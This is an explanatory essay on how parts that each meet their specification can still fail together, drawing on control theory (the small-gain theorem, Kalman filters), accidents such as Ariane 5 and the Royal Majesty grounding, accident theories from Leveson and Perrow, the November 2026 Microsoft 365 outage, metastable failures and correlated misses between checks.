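If engineers cannot bring the gain below 1, they can limit the number of steps. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) takes this approach for closely spaced lines of vehicles, where some growth is unavoidable. It simulates 30 vehicles and calculates the maximum safe length of a line from the growing demands on their engines and brakes. For example, if the gain were 1.1 and no disturbance could be allowed to more than triple, the limit would be 11 followers.

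### The small-gain theorem

In a loop, a disturbance passes through the same parts repeatedly. Suppose part S₁ sends its output to part S₂, and S₂ sends its output back to S₁. The loop can be unstable even when each part is stable on its own, meaning that a finite input to that part never produces an infinite output.

*On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966) shows that if the gain around a feedback loop is less than one, the loop's response is bounded, so errors cannot grow without limit. This holds even when the output is not proportional to the input, or when the parts change over time.

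Gain here means the largest amplification over all possible inputs. The lecture notes *Input–output stability* measure the size of a signal, written ‖u‖, by the square root of its total energy, and define the gain of a part S as

γ(S) = the largest possible value of ‖S(u)‖ / ‖u‖

The small-gain theorem then says that the loop is stable if

γ(S₁) × γ(S₂) < 1

The proof follows one signal around the loop. Let r₁ and r₂ be disturbances from outside, and x₁ the total input to S₁. That input consists of r₁ plus whatever comes back from S₂. The part that comes back is no larger than γ(S₂) times the sum of ‖r₂‖ and γ(S₁)‖x₁‖. Collecting the terms in x₁ gives

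‖x₁‖ ≤ (‖r₁‖ + γ(S₂)‖r₂‖) / (1 − γ(S₁)γ(S₂))

The denominator is 1 minus the loop gain, which corresponds to a in the error recursion's 1 − a. If one part has a gain of 2 and the other 0.4, the loop gain is 0.8, and a disturbance at the input of S₁ can grow at most fivefold.

A specification can use this by giving each part a limit on its gain. Two teams can then check their parts separately, and the loop will be stable if both parts stay within their limits. Here local checks do secure a system-level property, because they limit the quantity that determines it. But the gain is hard to establish, because testing a few signals shows only the largest amplification among those signals. For example, a car that smooths rapid fluctuations may still enlarge slow ones.

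The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. *Input–output stability* gives the example of a loop in which one part has a gain of 2 and the other multiplies the signal by K and subtracts the result at the input. The theorem guarantees stability only for K below 1/2, but the loop is stable for every positive K because the feedback opposes the disturbance. If the second part added its result instead, the loop would become unstable at K = 1/2. The theorem uses only the sizes of the signals, so it gives the same limit in both cases, and that limit must be low enough for the worse one.

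A loop gain above one is a reason for closer analysis but does not establish a fault. In networks, the paths may also change during a failure, for example when traffic diverted from one overloaded route overloads the next.

### Two optimal parts with almost no margin

A loop may not tolerate small errors even if each of its parts meets a high standard. In a standard problem in control engineering, this happens with two parts that are both optimal.

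The first part is a controller that uses the system's exact state to choose how hard to push the system. It minimises a weighted total of the system's deviations and the effort of correcting them. The second part, a Kalman filter, estimates the state from noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the next measurement, then uses the difference between the predicted and actual measurements to correct its estimate. Its estimates have the smallest average squared error if its model of the system and the noise is right.

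Under that condition, engineers can design the parts separately and the combination is also optimal. But a motor may be slightly stronger or weaker than the model assumes. Let m be its actual strength as a multiple of the assumed value, so that m = 1 means the model is exact.

Given the exact state, the optimal controller keeps the system stable for any m above 1/2. The motor could be ten times too strong. This guarantee disappears when the controller has to rely on the filter's estimate, as a system with only two state variables is enough to show:

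dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

Here u is the command to the motor and w is random noise. The only measurement is x₁, with some added noise. The best controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by −f, and the best filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between measurement and prediction, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The number q is the weight on deviations relative to effort, and σ is the strength of the noise w relative to the measurement noise. For the combined system to be stable, m must satisfy

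m < 1 + 1/(df)

With q and σ both equal to 1, the motor can be at most 5.6% too strong. With both at 10,000, the limit is about 0.01%. Giving more weight to accuracy (a larger q) and allowing for more noise (a larger σ) therefore makes the system tolerate less error in the motor. No choice of q and σ raises the limit above 6.25%.

The errors grow because of a feedback loop that exists only when the model is inexact. The filter uses the command u to predict how the system will move. Unless m = 1, the command's actual effect differs from the prediction, so every command creates an estimation error. The controller responds to the faulty estimate with another command, which creates more error. The strength of the loop depends on the product of m − 1, d and f, so high gains in the controller and filter can make a tiny modelling error dangerous.

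Testing the controller with exact measurements would show a large margin, and testing the filter with an exact model would show accurate estimates. Neither test would include the new loop created by combining them. Many such combinations work well, but engineers have to calculate the margin for each complete design. They can often improve it by designing the filter for extra, fictitious noise, which makes the filter less than optimal for the original model.

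### Drift that a residual test does not detect

A Kalman filter produces a natural quantity to monitor. The difference between each measurement and its prediction is called the residual, and the filter also calculates how large residuals should typically be. A common test, which *Fault-Tolerant SINS/Doppler Radar/Odometer Integrated Navigation Method Based on Two-Stage Fault Detection Structure* describes for vehicle navigation, compares the two. For a single measurement it calculates

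λ = r² / A

where r is the residual and A its expected variance. With several measurements, r is a list of residuals and the formula also allows for correlations between them. If everything works properly, λ follows a known distribution, the chi-square, and the test raises an alarm when λ exceeds a threshold. For one measurement and a 5% rate of false alarms, the threshold is 3.84, or a residual of about two standard deviations.

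This works well for sudden faults. A gradual drift is harder to detect, because the filter adjusts to it. Suppose a filter is tracking a stationary object, and moves its estimate a fraction K of the way towards each new measurement. The sensor then starts to drift by an amount g per reading. Leaving out random noise, the residuals follow

rₙ₊₁ = (1 − K)rₙ + g

The residual follows the same error recursion, with a gain below 1, so it settles at g/K. The error in the estimate does not settle, because the estimate follows the sensor.

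Suppose the sensor drifts by 0.1 metres per reading, K is 0.2, and residuals normally have a standard deviation of 2 metres. The drift shifts the average residual by only 0.5 metres, which raises the alarm rate from 5% to about 5.7%. The estimate is nearly 10 metres off after 100 readings and nearly 100 metres off after 1,000, but the residuals look the same at both points.

Tests that combine many residuals are better at detecting small shifts. In this example, the average of 100 residuals would normally scatter by about 0.2 metres, so a shift of 0.5 metres would stand out. *Fault-Tolerant SINS/Doppler Radar/Odometer Integrated Navigation Method Based on Two-Stage Fault Detection Structure* therefore adds a second test that accumulates evidence over time.

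Even good detectors need time to respond. *Multi-Source, Fault-Tolerant, and Robust Navigation Method for Tightly Coupled GNSS/5G/IMU System* describes a test that added a drift of 0.1 metres per second to the signals from one satellite and one 5G base station. The alarms came after 36 to 42 seconds, when each signal was about 4 metres off. In a test where only the satellite signal drifted, detecting and excluding the fault reduced the largest position error from 7.54 metres to 1.26.

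The filter's own estimate of its accuracy is little protection, because the filter calculates it from its model without knowing the actual errors. Nahi and Schaefer (1972) use the term divergence for a filter whose calculated uncertainty has become inconsistent with its real errors. *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter* (Price, 1968) describes the real uncertainty with a separate recursion, which stays bounded only under certain conditions.

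A filter can diverge if its model treats a slowly moving object as stationary. The filter then gives each new reading less weight than the last, since the best estimate for a stationary object is the average of all readings. If the object moves 0.1 metres per reading and the measurement noise is 2 metres, the calculated uncertainty after 100 readings is 0.2 metres, but the real error is about 5 metres. In this case the residuals eventually reveal the problem, because they grow along with the error. In *Kalman Filter Properties*, Gustafsson and Hendeby recommend redesigning the filter if the cause is a wrong model of the system or its sensors, and restarting it if the cause is bad or missing data or numerical problems.

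A residual test cannot detect drift in a quantity that has no effect on the measurements. For example, a ship may measure only its heading and its speed through the water. If a current carries the water sideways at one knot, both instruments remain correct and every residual looks normal, but after 24 hours the ship is 24 nautical miles off course. If the filter's model includes position, its calculated uncertainty about position will still grow. Gustafsson and Hendeby call the calculated uncertainty the "natural indicator" of whether the measurements can determine a quantity. But if the designer has left the current out of the model, the calculated uncertainty will be too small.

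On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

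The autopilot had a check that resembled a residual test. It calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning, using heading and speed since the last known position, and compared the result with the position from the GPS receiver. A difference of more than 200 metres would set off an alarm. But the NTSB found that about 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable had come loose and the receiver had switched to dead reckoning too. The autopilot's software could not detect the change. Both positions now ignored wind and current, so they could agree to within 200 metres while the ship drifted more than 20 kilometres. The autopilot could also accept positions from Loran-C, a system of radio transmitters on land. Comparing the GPS and Loran-C positions would probably have exposed the drift, since Loran-C did not depend on the GPS antenna or on dead reckoning.

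## How can parts that each meet their specification fail together?

The *Royal Majesty* ran aground because of how its autopilot and GPS receiver interacted, even though each worked as designed. The best-documented failure of this kind happened a year later.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5, carrying four research satellites, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movements and sends the data to the main computer. The unit came from the older Ariane 4 and ran practically the same software.

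Part of that software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. The calculation only makes sense while the rocket stands still, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Engineers had asked for this more than ten years earlier so that, if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, they could resume it without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the designers kept it. The board presumed that they did not want to change software that worked.

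The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path the number stayed below that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit and the conversion failed about 30 seconds after lift-off. The programmers had known that conversions of seven variables could fail in this way. They protected four but left the other three, including this one, unprotected because the computer had a workload target of 80% and they reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large margin.

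The specification required the unit to report any such error, save the details and shut down. The rocket's identical backup unit had shut down for the same reason 0.05 seconds earlier. The active unit then sent the main computer diagnostic data, which the computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

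Shutting down a unit after a random hardware fault is sensible because its backup will probably still work. If each unit broke down independently on one flight in 1,000, both would break down on only one flight in a million. But two copies of the same program make the same error when given the same flight data. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of guarding only against random hardware failures, and pointed out that the rule had switched off two healthy units. The Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates.

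The supplier had tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5. But nobody tested it on Ariane 5's flight path, because the project's partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification. The project also simulated many complete flights, using software in place of the two inertial units. It had originally planned to include the real units, but dropped them in 1992. The board considered its reasons for dropping them technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that the unit's own tests, or its service on Ariane 4, had validated it for the new rocket. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real flight path and reproduced the failure.

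The unit met its specification even in the way it shut down. The board still blamed "specification and design errors" in its software, so one could also call it a faulty part. But the same software had never failed this way on Ariane 4, and examining the unit alone could not have shown that it was wrong for Ariane 5 because someone had to compare it with the new flight path.

The loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 involved a part that broke its specification, although people often present it as a case in which every part met its own. The requirements called for metric units. NASA (2009) recounts that the contractor delivered ground software that worked in English units, and that the checks before launch did not catch this. The program reported the push of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-seconds. The navigation software read the figures as newton-seconds, so it underestimated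 each push by a factor of 4.45 and calculated a wrong trajectory. Testing the contractor's program against its specification should have been enough to catch the error, and a test of the whole chain would have offered a second chance. SpaceNews lists eight contributing factors from the investigation, including the lack of complete end-to-end verification and too little attention to the mission as a total system.

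### Contracts between parts

An assume-guarantee contract states what a part promises, provided that its surroundings meet stated assumptions. Computer scientists write it as

⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩

which means that whenever the surroundings of part M satisfy the assumption A, M satisfies the guarantee G. Now let M₁ supply data to M₂. Let E be what the engineers know about the environment and P the property they want from the whole. They can conclude ⟨E⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩, meaning that the two parts running together in that environment have the property, if they show five things:

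1. E implies A₁.
2. ⟨A₁⟩ M₁ ⟨G₁⟩
3. E and G₁ together imply A₂.
4. ⟨A₂⟩ M₂ ⟨G₂⟩
5. G₁ and G₂ together imply P.

The environment satisfies M₁'s assumption, so M₁ meets its guarantee. That guarantee and the environment together satisfy M₂'s assumption, so M₂ meets its guarantee. The two guarantees together imply P.

The rule saves a lot of work. If each of ten parts can be in 1,000 different states, the whole can be in up to 10³⁰, far too many to examine one by one, but separate teams can examine 1,000 states each. These separate checks can establish only lines 2 and 4, though, which each concern a single part. Lines 1, 3 and 5 concern how the parts fit each other and the world. A project can therefore pass every local check and still lack a proof of P because nobody was assigned to establish those three lines.

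To discharge an assumption is to show that something guarantees it. For Ariane's inertial unit, A₁ included the condition that the velocity number stay below 32,767, and E was the flight path of Ariane 5. Line 2 was true, but line 1 was false. Nobody noticed because the unit's specification included neither the limit nor the flight path. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that declaring the unit's limits, which it thought should be mandatory for critical equipment, would have revealed the mismatch.

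The computer scientists Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer went further in 1997, arguing that the programmers should have written the limit into the software as a condition that any reuse would have to respect. The engineer Ken Garlington objected that people who believed the limit to be unreachable might never have written the condition, and that even if they had, tests that left out the real flight path could not have violated it. Both points seem right. Writing an assumption down makes it possible to check, but somebody still has to think of it and then compare it with the new environment.

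The five lines run in one direction, from M₁ to M₂. Two parts often depend on each other, and then the argument can become circular. Suppose a buyer's program promises to pay once the goods have been sent, and a seller's program promises to send the goods once the buyer has paid. In symbols:

⟨G₂⟩ M₁ ⟨G₁⟩ and ⟨G₁⟩ M₂ ⟨G₂⟩

It is tempting to conclude that both G₁ and G₂ hold. But if both programs wait for ever, neither has broken its promise.

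Two parts can safely rely on each other's guarantees if each relies only on what the other has already done. Suppose both guarantees hold at the start, and each part keeps its guarantee at step n + 1 provided that the other has kept its own up to step n. Then both guarantees hold at every step. This reasoning works for guarantees that something bad never happens, such as "the tank never overflows", but not for guarantees that something good eventually happens, such as "the goods are delivered", because a part can postpone the good event at every step. Similarly, under the small-gain theorem, parts that exchange signals in a loop can rely on each other's limits if the loop gain is below one.

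Even the safe version protects the system only while every part meets its specification. Once one part fails to, the other part's assumption is false, and its own specification no longer guarantees how it will behave. The specification for Ariane's main computer, for example, didn't cover how it would steer on diagnostic data.

A third weakness is that a contract covers only the properties it specifies. Suppose ten programs share a processor, and each one's contract requires correct results using at most 20% of it. Each program passes its test alone, but together they can demand 200% of the processor, and then some results arrive late or not at all. If the contracts specify the values of the results but not their timing, the proof can be valid and the system can still hang. Load and timing are easy to leave out because they belong to no single part. Limits on them can also conflict with other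 goals. On Ariane, the programmers left three variables unprotected partly to stay within the limit on load.

### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, builds a theory of accidents on such cases in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She distinguishes component failure accidents, in which one or more parts stop doing what their designers specified, from component interaction accidents, in which the harm comes from how the parts act on each other and every part may be working as specified.

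One example comes from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz. A computer controlled a reactor by adjusting the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had instructions to make the computer hold all its settings and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, so the computer sounded the alarm and held its settings. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low flow. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, even though the sensor, the alarm and the program had all worked as specified.

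More reliable parts would not have prevented this, so Leveson argues that reliability and safety are different properties. A part can also be unreliable but safe. For example, a lift brake designed to lock when the cable goes slack may also lock when it shouldn't, which strands the passengers but doesn't let them fall.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Designers state constraints, such as "the cooling must match the catalyst", and then decide which program, operator, manager or regulator enforces each one. Each enforcer needs some power over the level below and feedback from it. An accident happens when the control over a constraint is missing or inadequate. In Leveson's account, every controller also has a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. Many accidents start when that model is wrong. In the model used by Ariane's main computer, the rocket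 was pointing the wrong way, and the computer's steering commands were correct for that model. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* believed their ship was on course when it was not.

An investigator looking for the broken part might stop at the failed conversion on Ariane. One following Leveson would focus on the constraint, and would also ask why nothing prevented the main computer from steering on data that weren't measurements, and who on the project was responsible for comparing the old equipment with the new flight path.

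The theory is somewhat imprecise. After any accident, someone can name a control that would have prevented it, so it is hard to imagine an accident that would refute the theory. Whether an accident counts as a component failure or an interaction also depends on the specification. If the reactor's specification had included "never let the temperature exceed the limit", the same behaviour would have been a failure of the computer. Leveson would probably accept this, since she holds that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. A fairer test of the theory would be an experiment on whether people who use it to look for hazards in advance find ones that others miss.

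### Are such accidents normal?

Leveson, an engineer, thinks better control can prevent most of these accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will produce such accidents whatever their managers do.

Perrow's argument depends on two features of a system. The first is complex interaction, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that there is so little slack between events that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so unexpected things happen, but there is usually time to deal with them. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow rated nuclear plants high on both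 complexity and coupling.

At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the controls were signaling the valve to open. Believing that the reactor had too much water, the operators cut back the emergency supply. The stuck valve was a manageable fault that became a disaster because the light was misleading and the operators reacted reasonably to it. Since the valve had broken, the accident was not purely a case of interaction between working parts.

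Perrow argues that good management cannot prevent these accidents because complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of organisation. In a complex system, the people on the spot need freedom to improvise, because nobody can write rules for interactions they did not foresee. A tightly coupled system leaves no time to improvise, so people must follow prepared orders from the centre exactly. An organisation that faces both cannot be centralised and decentralised at once. Adding safety devices may not help either, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

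Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, responded by studying organisations that seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear power plant, all of which ran hazardous operations with few serious accidents. They found that the carriers followed a strict hierarchy in routine work, but when trouble came, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, regardless of rank. Any member of the deck crew could stop a landing. People trained constantly, watched each other's work and were praised for reporting their own mistakes. If an organisation can change its structure to suit the situation, Perrow's dilemma is less absolute than he believed.

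This reply's weakness is how the researchers chose their cases. They picked organisations with good records and described what they had in common, but an organisation with a bad record may also train hard and have strict rules. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined a different sample, the records of American nuclear weapons operations. He found a long series of near misses, some caused by safety measures, in operations that had never produced an accidental nuclear explosion and looked very reliable. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the near misses better.

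Leveson and three colleagues (2009) criticised both camps in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Air traffic control is safe, they argued, partly because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. This shows, against Perrow, that designers can choose how tightly a system is coupled, but it isn't evidence that people can master a tightly coupled one. The point that coupling can be chosen seems the most useful outcome of the dispute, because neither theory predicts how often accidents will happen, and there are too few comparable organisations to measure the rate well. Loosening the coupling has drawbacks, since keeping aircraft far apart means fewer fit in the same airspace, and idle servers cost as much as busy ones.

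### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Large computer services have both of Perrow's features, and they fail often enough to study. On Thursday 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, became unreachable for most of its users, as did many other parts of Microsoft 365. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultancy's summary of Microsoft's final report, the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 UTC on Friday. Its severity varied by region and time. Microsoft ruled out any involvement of AI, so the outage is evidence about conventional software and operations.

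The outage began with an update that Microsoft had made in July to its network gateway servers, which pass users' requests to services such as Exchange. The update was meant to fix an earlier problem, but it introduced a defect in an internal Windows process. Programs use locks to stop two tasks from changing the same data at once, so a task has to wait while another holds the lock. Under heavy load, the updated servers had so many tasks waiting for locks that they ran out of processing power and memory.

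The update had passed its load tests. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that these tests concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. That is usually the cautious choice, on the assumption that software that copes on a weak machine will also cope on a strong one. The assumption failed for this defect because more cores can run more tasks at once, which creates more competition for the same lock.

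Microsoft also released the update gradually over several weeks. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes the company as saying it saw no problems during that time or for more than three months afterwards. A gradual release tests a change only against the conditions that occur during the release, and the conditions that caused this failure did not occur together until November.

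Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version of 20 November, lists three:

- Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers.
- Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the gateways that Exchange uses.
- North American traffic was at its daily peak.

Microsoft considers all three normal, even together, and says they would have done no harm without the defect. It had described the missing capacity differently in its preliminary report, saying that an unrelated issue from the day before had put nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service.

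An example with invented numbers shows how such conditions combine. Suppose every server has passed a test at 100 units of traffic, but the defect makes it stall above 68. Each server normally receives 40 units in quiet hours and 55 at the daily peak. Teams adds a tenth to the total traffic, and the remaining servers must also handle the work of the missing 14%.

| Conditions | Load on each working server |
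|---|---|
| Peak only | 55 |
| Peak and Teams | 61 |
| Peak and missing servers | 64 |
| Quiet hours, Teams and missing servers | 51 |
| Peak, Teams and missing servers | 70 |

Only the last row exceeds 68. An engineer who tested each condition alone, or any two together, would have found no problem. One who trusted the tested limit of 100 would have seen a comfortable margin in every row.

The network's safeguards then automatically sent traffic from unresponsive servers to healthy ones, as they do many times in ordinary operation. This works well when one server fails because of a problem the others don't share, but here it raised the load on servers with the same defect. In the invented example, if a further tenth of the servers stall, the load on the rest rises from 70 to 80, and each further loss raises it again. Constantin reports that the outage reached its worst point within two hours,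 with more than 80% of the servers unresponsive. If a fifth of the servers had to carry all the traffic, each would receive five times its usual share.

Other safeguards contributed to the failure or did not contain it. Microsoft keeps two independent gateway systems, and Teams had switched to the Exchange gateways from the other system after a fault about 15 hours earlier. Microsoft also divides its infrastructure into separate units of capacity, with gaps between them. According to Information Age, a separate issue prevented these gaps from containing the failure, and it spread around the world. In Perrow's terms, the designers had tried to loosen the coupling, but it was tighter that day than they thought.

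The engineers took about three hours from the first high-priority alert to work out what was happening. Load on the surviving servers was high because so many others were gone. It looked like a surge in demand, although total traffic had not risen. The monitoring showed an accurate figure that suggested the wrong cause, which is an example of what Perrow meant by complexity.

Engineers usually fix a bad software change with a rollback, which returns a system to its previous version. Companies also put new code behind feature flags, switches that can turn it off at once. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive whom Constantin quotes, said that these tools could not quickly undo the change because the bug was several months old. The engineers had to write a new update that returned the Windows code to its earlier behaviour. Rollback becomes less useful the longer a defect takes to cause a failure,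 because engineers are less likely to suspect the right change and more may depend on it.

Some losses outlasted the outage. Queued business email eventually arrived, but Microsoft admitted that some delayed messages to inactive consumer mailboxes expired, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). A feature that removes malicious emails after delivery also ran late because it lacked current threat information. The feature's own code was sound, but it depended on the infrastructure that had failed.

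### Failures that outlive their trigger

North American traffic peaked long before the outage ended. Engineers restarted servers during the American evening, but Information Age reports that the servers became unresponsive again as soon as they received traffic. Requests had piled up, and Microsoft's automated recovery could not handle such a broad failure.

Bronson, Charapko and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). In a metastable failure, a shock such as a burst of traffic or the loss of some machines pushes a system into a bad state, and the system stays there after the shock ends. In an ordinary overload, service recovers when the extra traffic stops. Haeberlen (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, distinguishes the two by whether throughput stays low after the shock ends.

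With the invented numbers, the same level of traffic can allow both a good and a bad state. In quiet hours, with Teams still on the gateways, there are 44 units of traffic for every server in the fleet. If all the servers are working, each carries 44 units and keeps working. If four fifths of them have stalled, the others receive 220 units each, so they stall too, and so does any server that an engineer restarts. The system recovers only if at least about 65% of the servers are running before the traffic returns, because each then carries 44/0.65, or just under 68 units. Otherwise the engineers must hold back the traffic or remove the defect.

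The real outage fits this pattern well but not perfectly. Teams traffic and missing capacity may have persisted for part of the night, so the shock may not have fully ended. The defect also made the servers far easier to overwhelm than they should have been. Bronson and colleagues claim, more surprisingly, that metastable failures can occur without any software bug, broken hardware or wrong setting. They blame features that improve efficiency or reliability.

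Retries are a simple example. Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and its users send 600. Each user's program tries again if it gets no answer within one second, up to three attempts in all. Retrying is sensible because most lost requests are isolated accidents. But if the service stops for ten seconds, every request goes unanswered and is sent twice more. The service soon receives 1,800 attempts a second, and about 16,000 are waiting when it restarts.

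The service answers the oldest requests first. The users' programs gave up on those long ago, so the answers are useless, and by the time the service reaches a newer request, that one has expired too. Users still send only 600 requests a second, which the service handled easily before, but each request still takes three attempts. The resulting 1,800 attempts a second exceed the capacity of 1,000, so the service runs at full speed without delivering any useful answers. It will recover if new requests fall below 333 a second, because three attempts at each would then total less than 1,000, or if the programs stop retrying.

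Below 333 requests a second, the service recovers from any shock by itself. Between 333 and 1,000, it works perfectly until a large enough shock arrives, and then it stays down. In normal operation, a service handling 600 requests a second performs the same as one handling 300. Companies have a reason to operate in the dangerous range, because staying below 333 leaves two thirds of the service's capacity idle.

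A cache can cause the same kind of failure. It keeps copies of common answers so that a slower database doesn't have to work them out each time. If the cache answers 90% of requests, the database handles only the other 10%, and its owners may buy one that can handle 30%. The cache and the database would each pass a test of its own performance. But if the cache loses its contents, the database receives every request, more than three times what it can handle. It then answers too late to refill the cache, so the overload continues.

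In all these cases, a mechanism that corrects small disturbances amplifies large ones. Rerouting protects users from the loss of one server, and retrying protects them from the loss of one message. But the feedback loop has a gain below one for small shocks and above one for large ones, so a system can pass a test with a small shock and still fail under a large one. Parts can also fail together without overload. For example, two programs that each balance a system in their own way can undo each other's changes indefinitely.

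Bronson and colleagues drew on a decade of running very large systems, and their examples are simplified versions of failures at Facebook, so other companies might not have had the same problem. To find out how common such failures are, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public incident reports from many organisations, large and small. These reports are an uneven sample, because companies choose what to publish and seldom describe failures that ended quickly.

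Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues on metastable failures but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. If he is right, designers of computer services can borrow methods from those fields. Bronson and colleagues could offer only improvised remedies for the metastable failures that engineers had already met, and regarded protection against unknown ones as an open problem. Haeberlen has since proposed a simple model for predicting whether a given system has metastable states. Such a prediction needs a description of how the parts respond to each other under stress, which separate specifications tend to leave out.

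## Why do several checks miss the same error?

Projects often deal with an imperfect check by adding another. If a code review and a set of tests each miss 10% of defects, together they miss 1% (10% of 10%) only if their misses are independent.

Let p be the miss rate of each check and r the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same defects. For each defect, set X to 1 if the first check misses it and to 0 otherwise, and define Y in the same way for the second check. The product XY is 1 only when both checks miss, so the average of XY is the probability that both miss. The covariance of X and Y is this average minus p². It also equals r times the variance of X, which is p(1 − p). Therefore

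P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p at 10% and r at 0.5, the result is 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. The second check catches 90% of all defects but only 45% of those the first missed. For the machine built from 100 passed parts, a second check with this correlation cuts the chance of a defective part to 73%, compared with 36% if the checks were uncorrelated.

If two checks have different miss rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both miss an error becomes p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where r is the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this formula to pairs of AI models and note that the joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two individual rates. Miss rates of 10% and 5% give a joint rate of 0.5% if the misses are independent, but it could be as high as 5% if they are correlated.

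It is hard to estimate r from ordinary use. When two checks disagree, someone can investigate, but when both pass a defective item, nothing prompts a second look. To measure r, a project needs defects it knows about from another source, such as faults that customers reported later or that testers planted.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting step picks the majority answer. Engineers use this method in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. In 1985 David Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed mathematically that the teams can make the same mistakes even if they never communicate.

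Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a typical version. On any one input, two separate teams fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the versions fail together with probability greater than p², because their failures cluster on the hard inputs.

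Several checks can miss the same defect because it is hard for all of them to spot. Suppose 20% of defects are hard to spot, two checks each miss half of those independently, and neither misses an easy one. Each check then misses 10% of all defects, and both miss 5% (20% × 25%), a correlation of 0.44. If their misses were uncorrelated, both would miss only 1%. Two checks that use different methods may do better, because a defect that is hard for one method may be easy for the other. The share that both miss can then drop below 1%, even if each still misses 10%. Changing the method can therefore help more than asking a second person to repeat the first one's work.

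Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

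The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and eight versions failed together on two of them. One pair of versions, from different universities, failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two if their failures had been independent.

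About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic but not in borderline cases with rounded numbers. Others forgot, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, since the specification was clear on both points.

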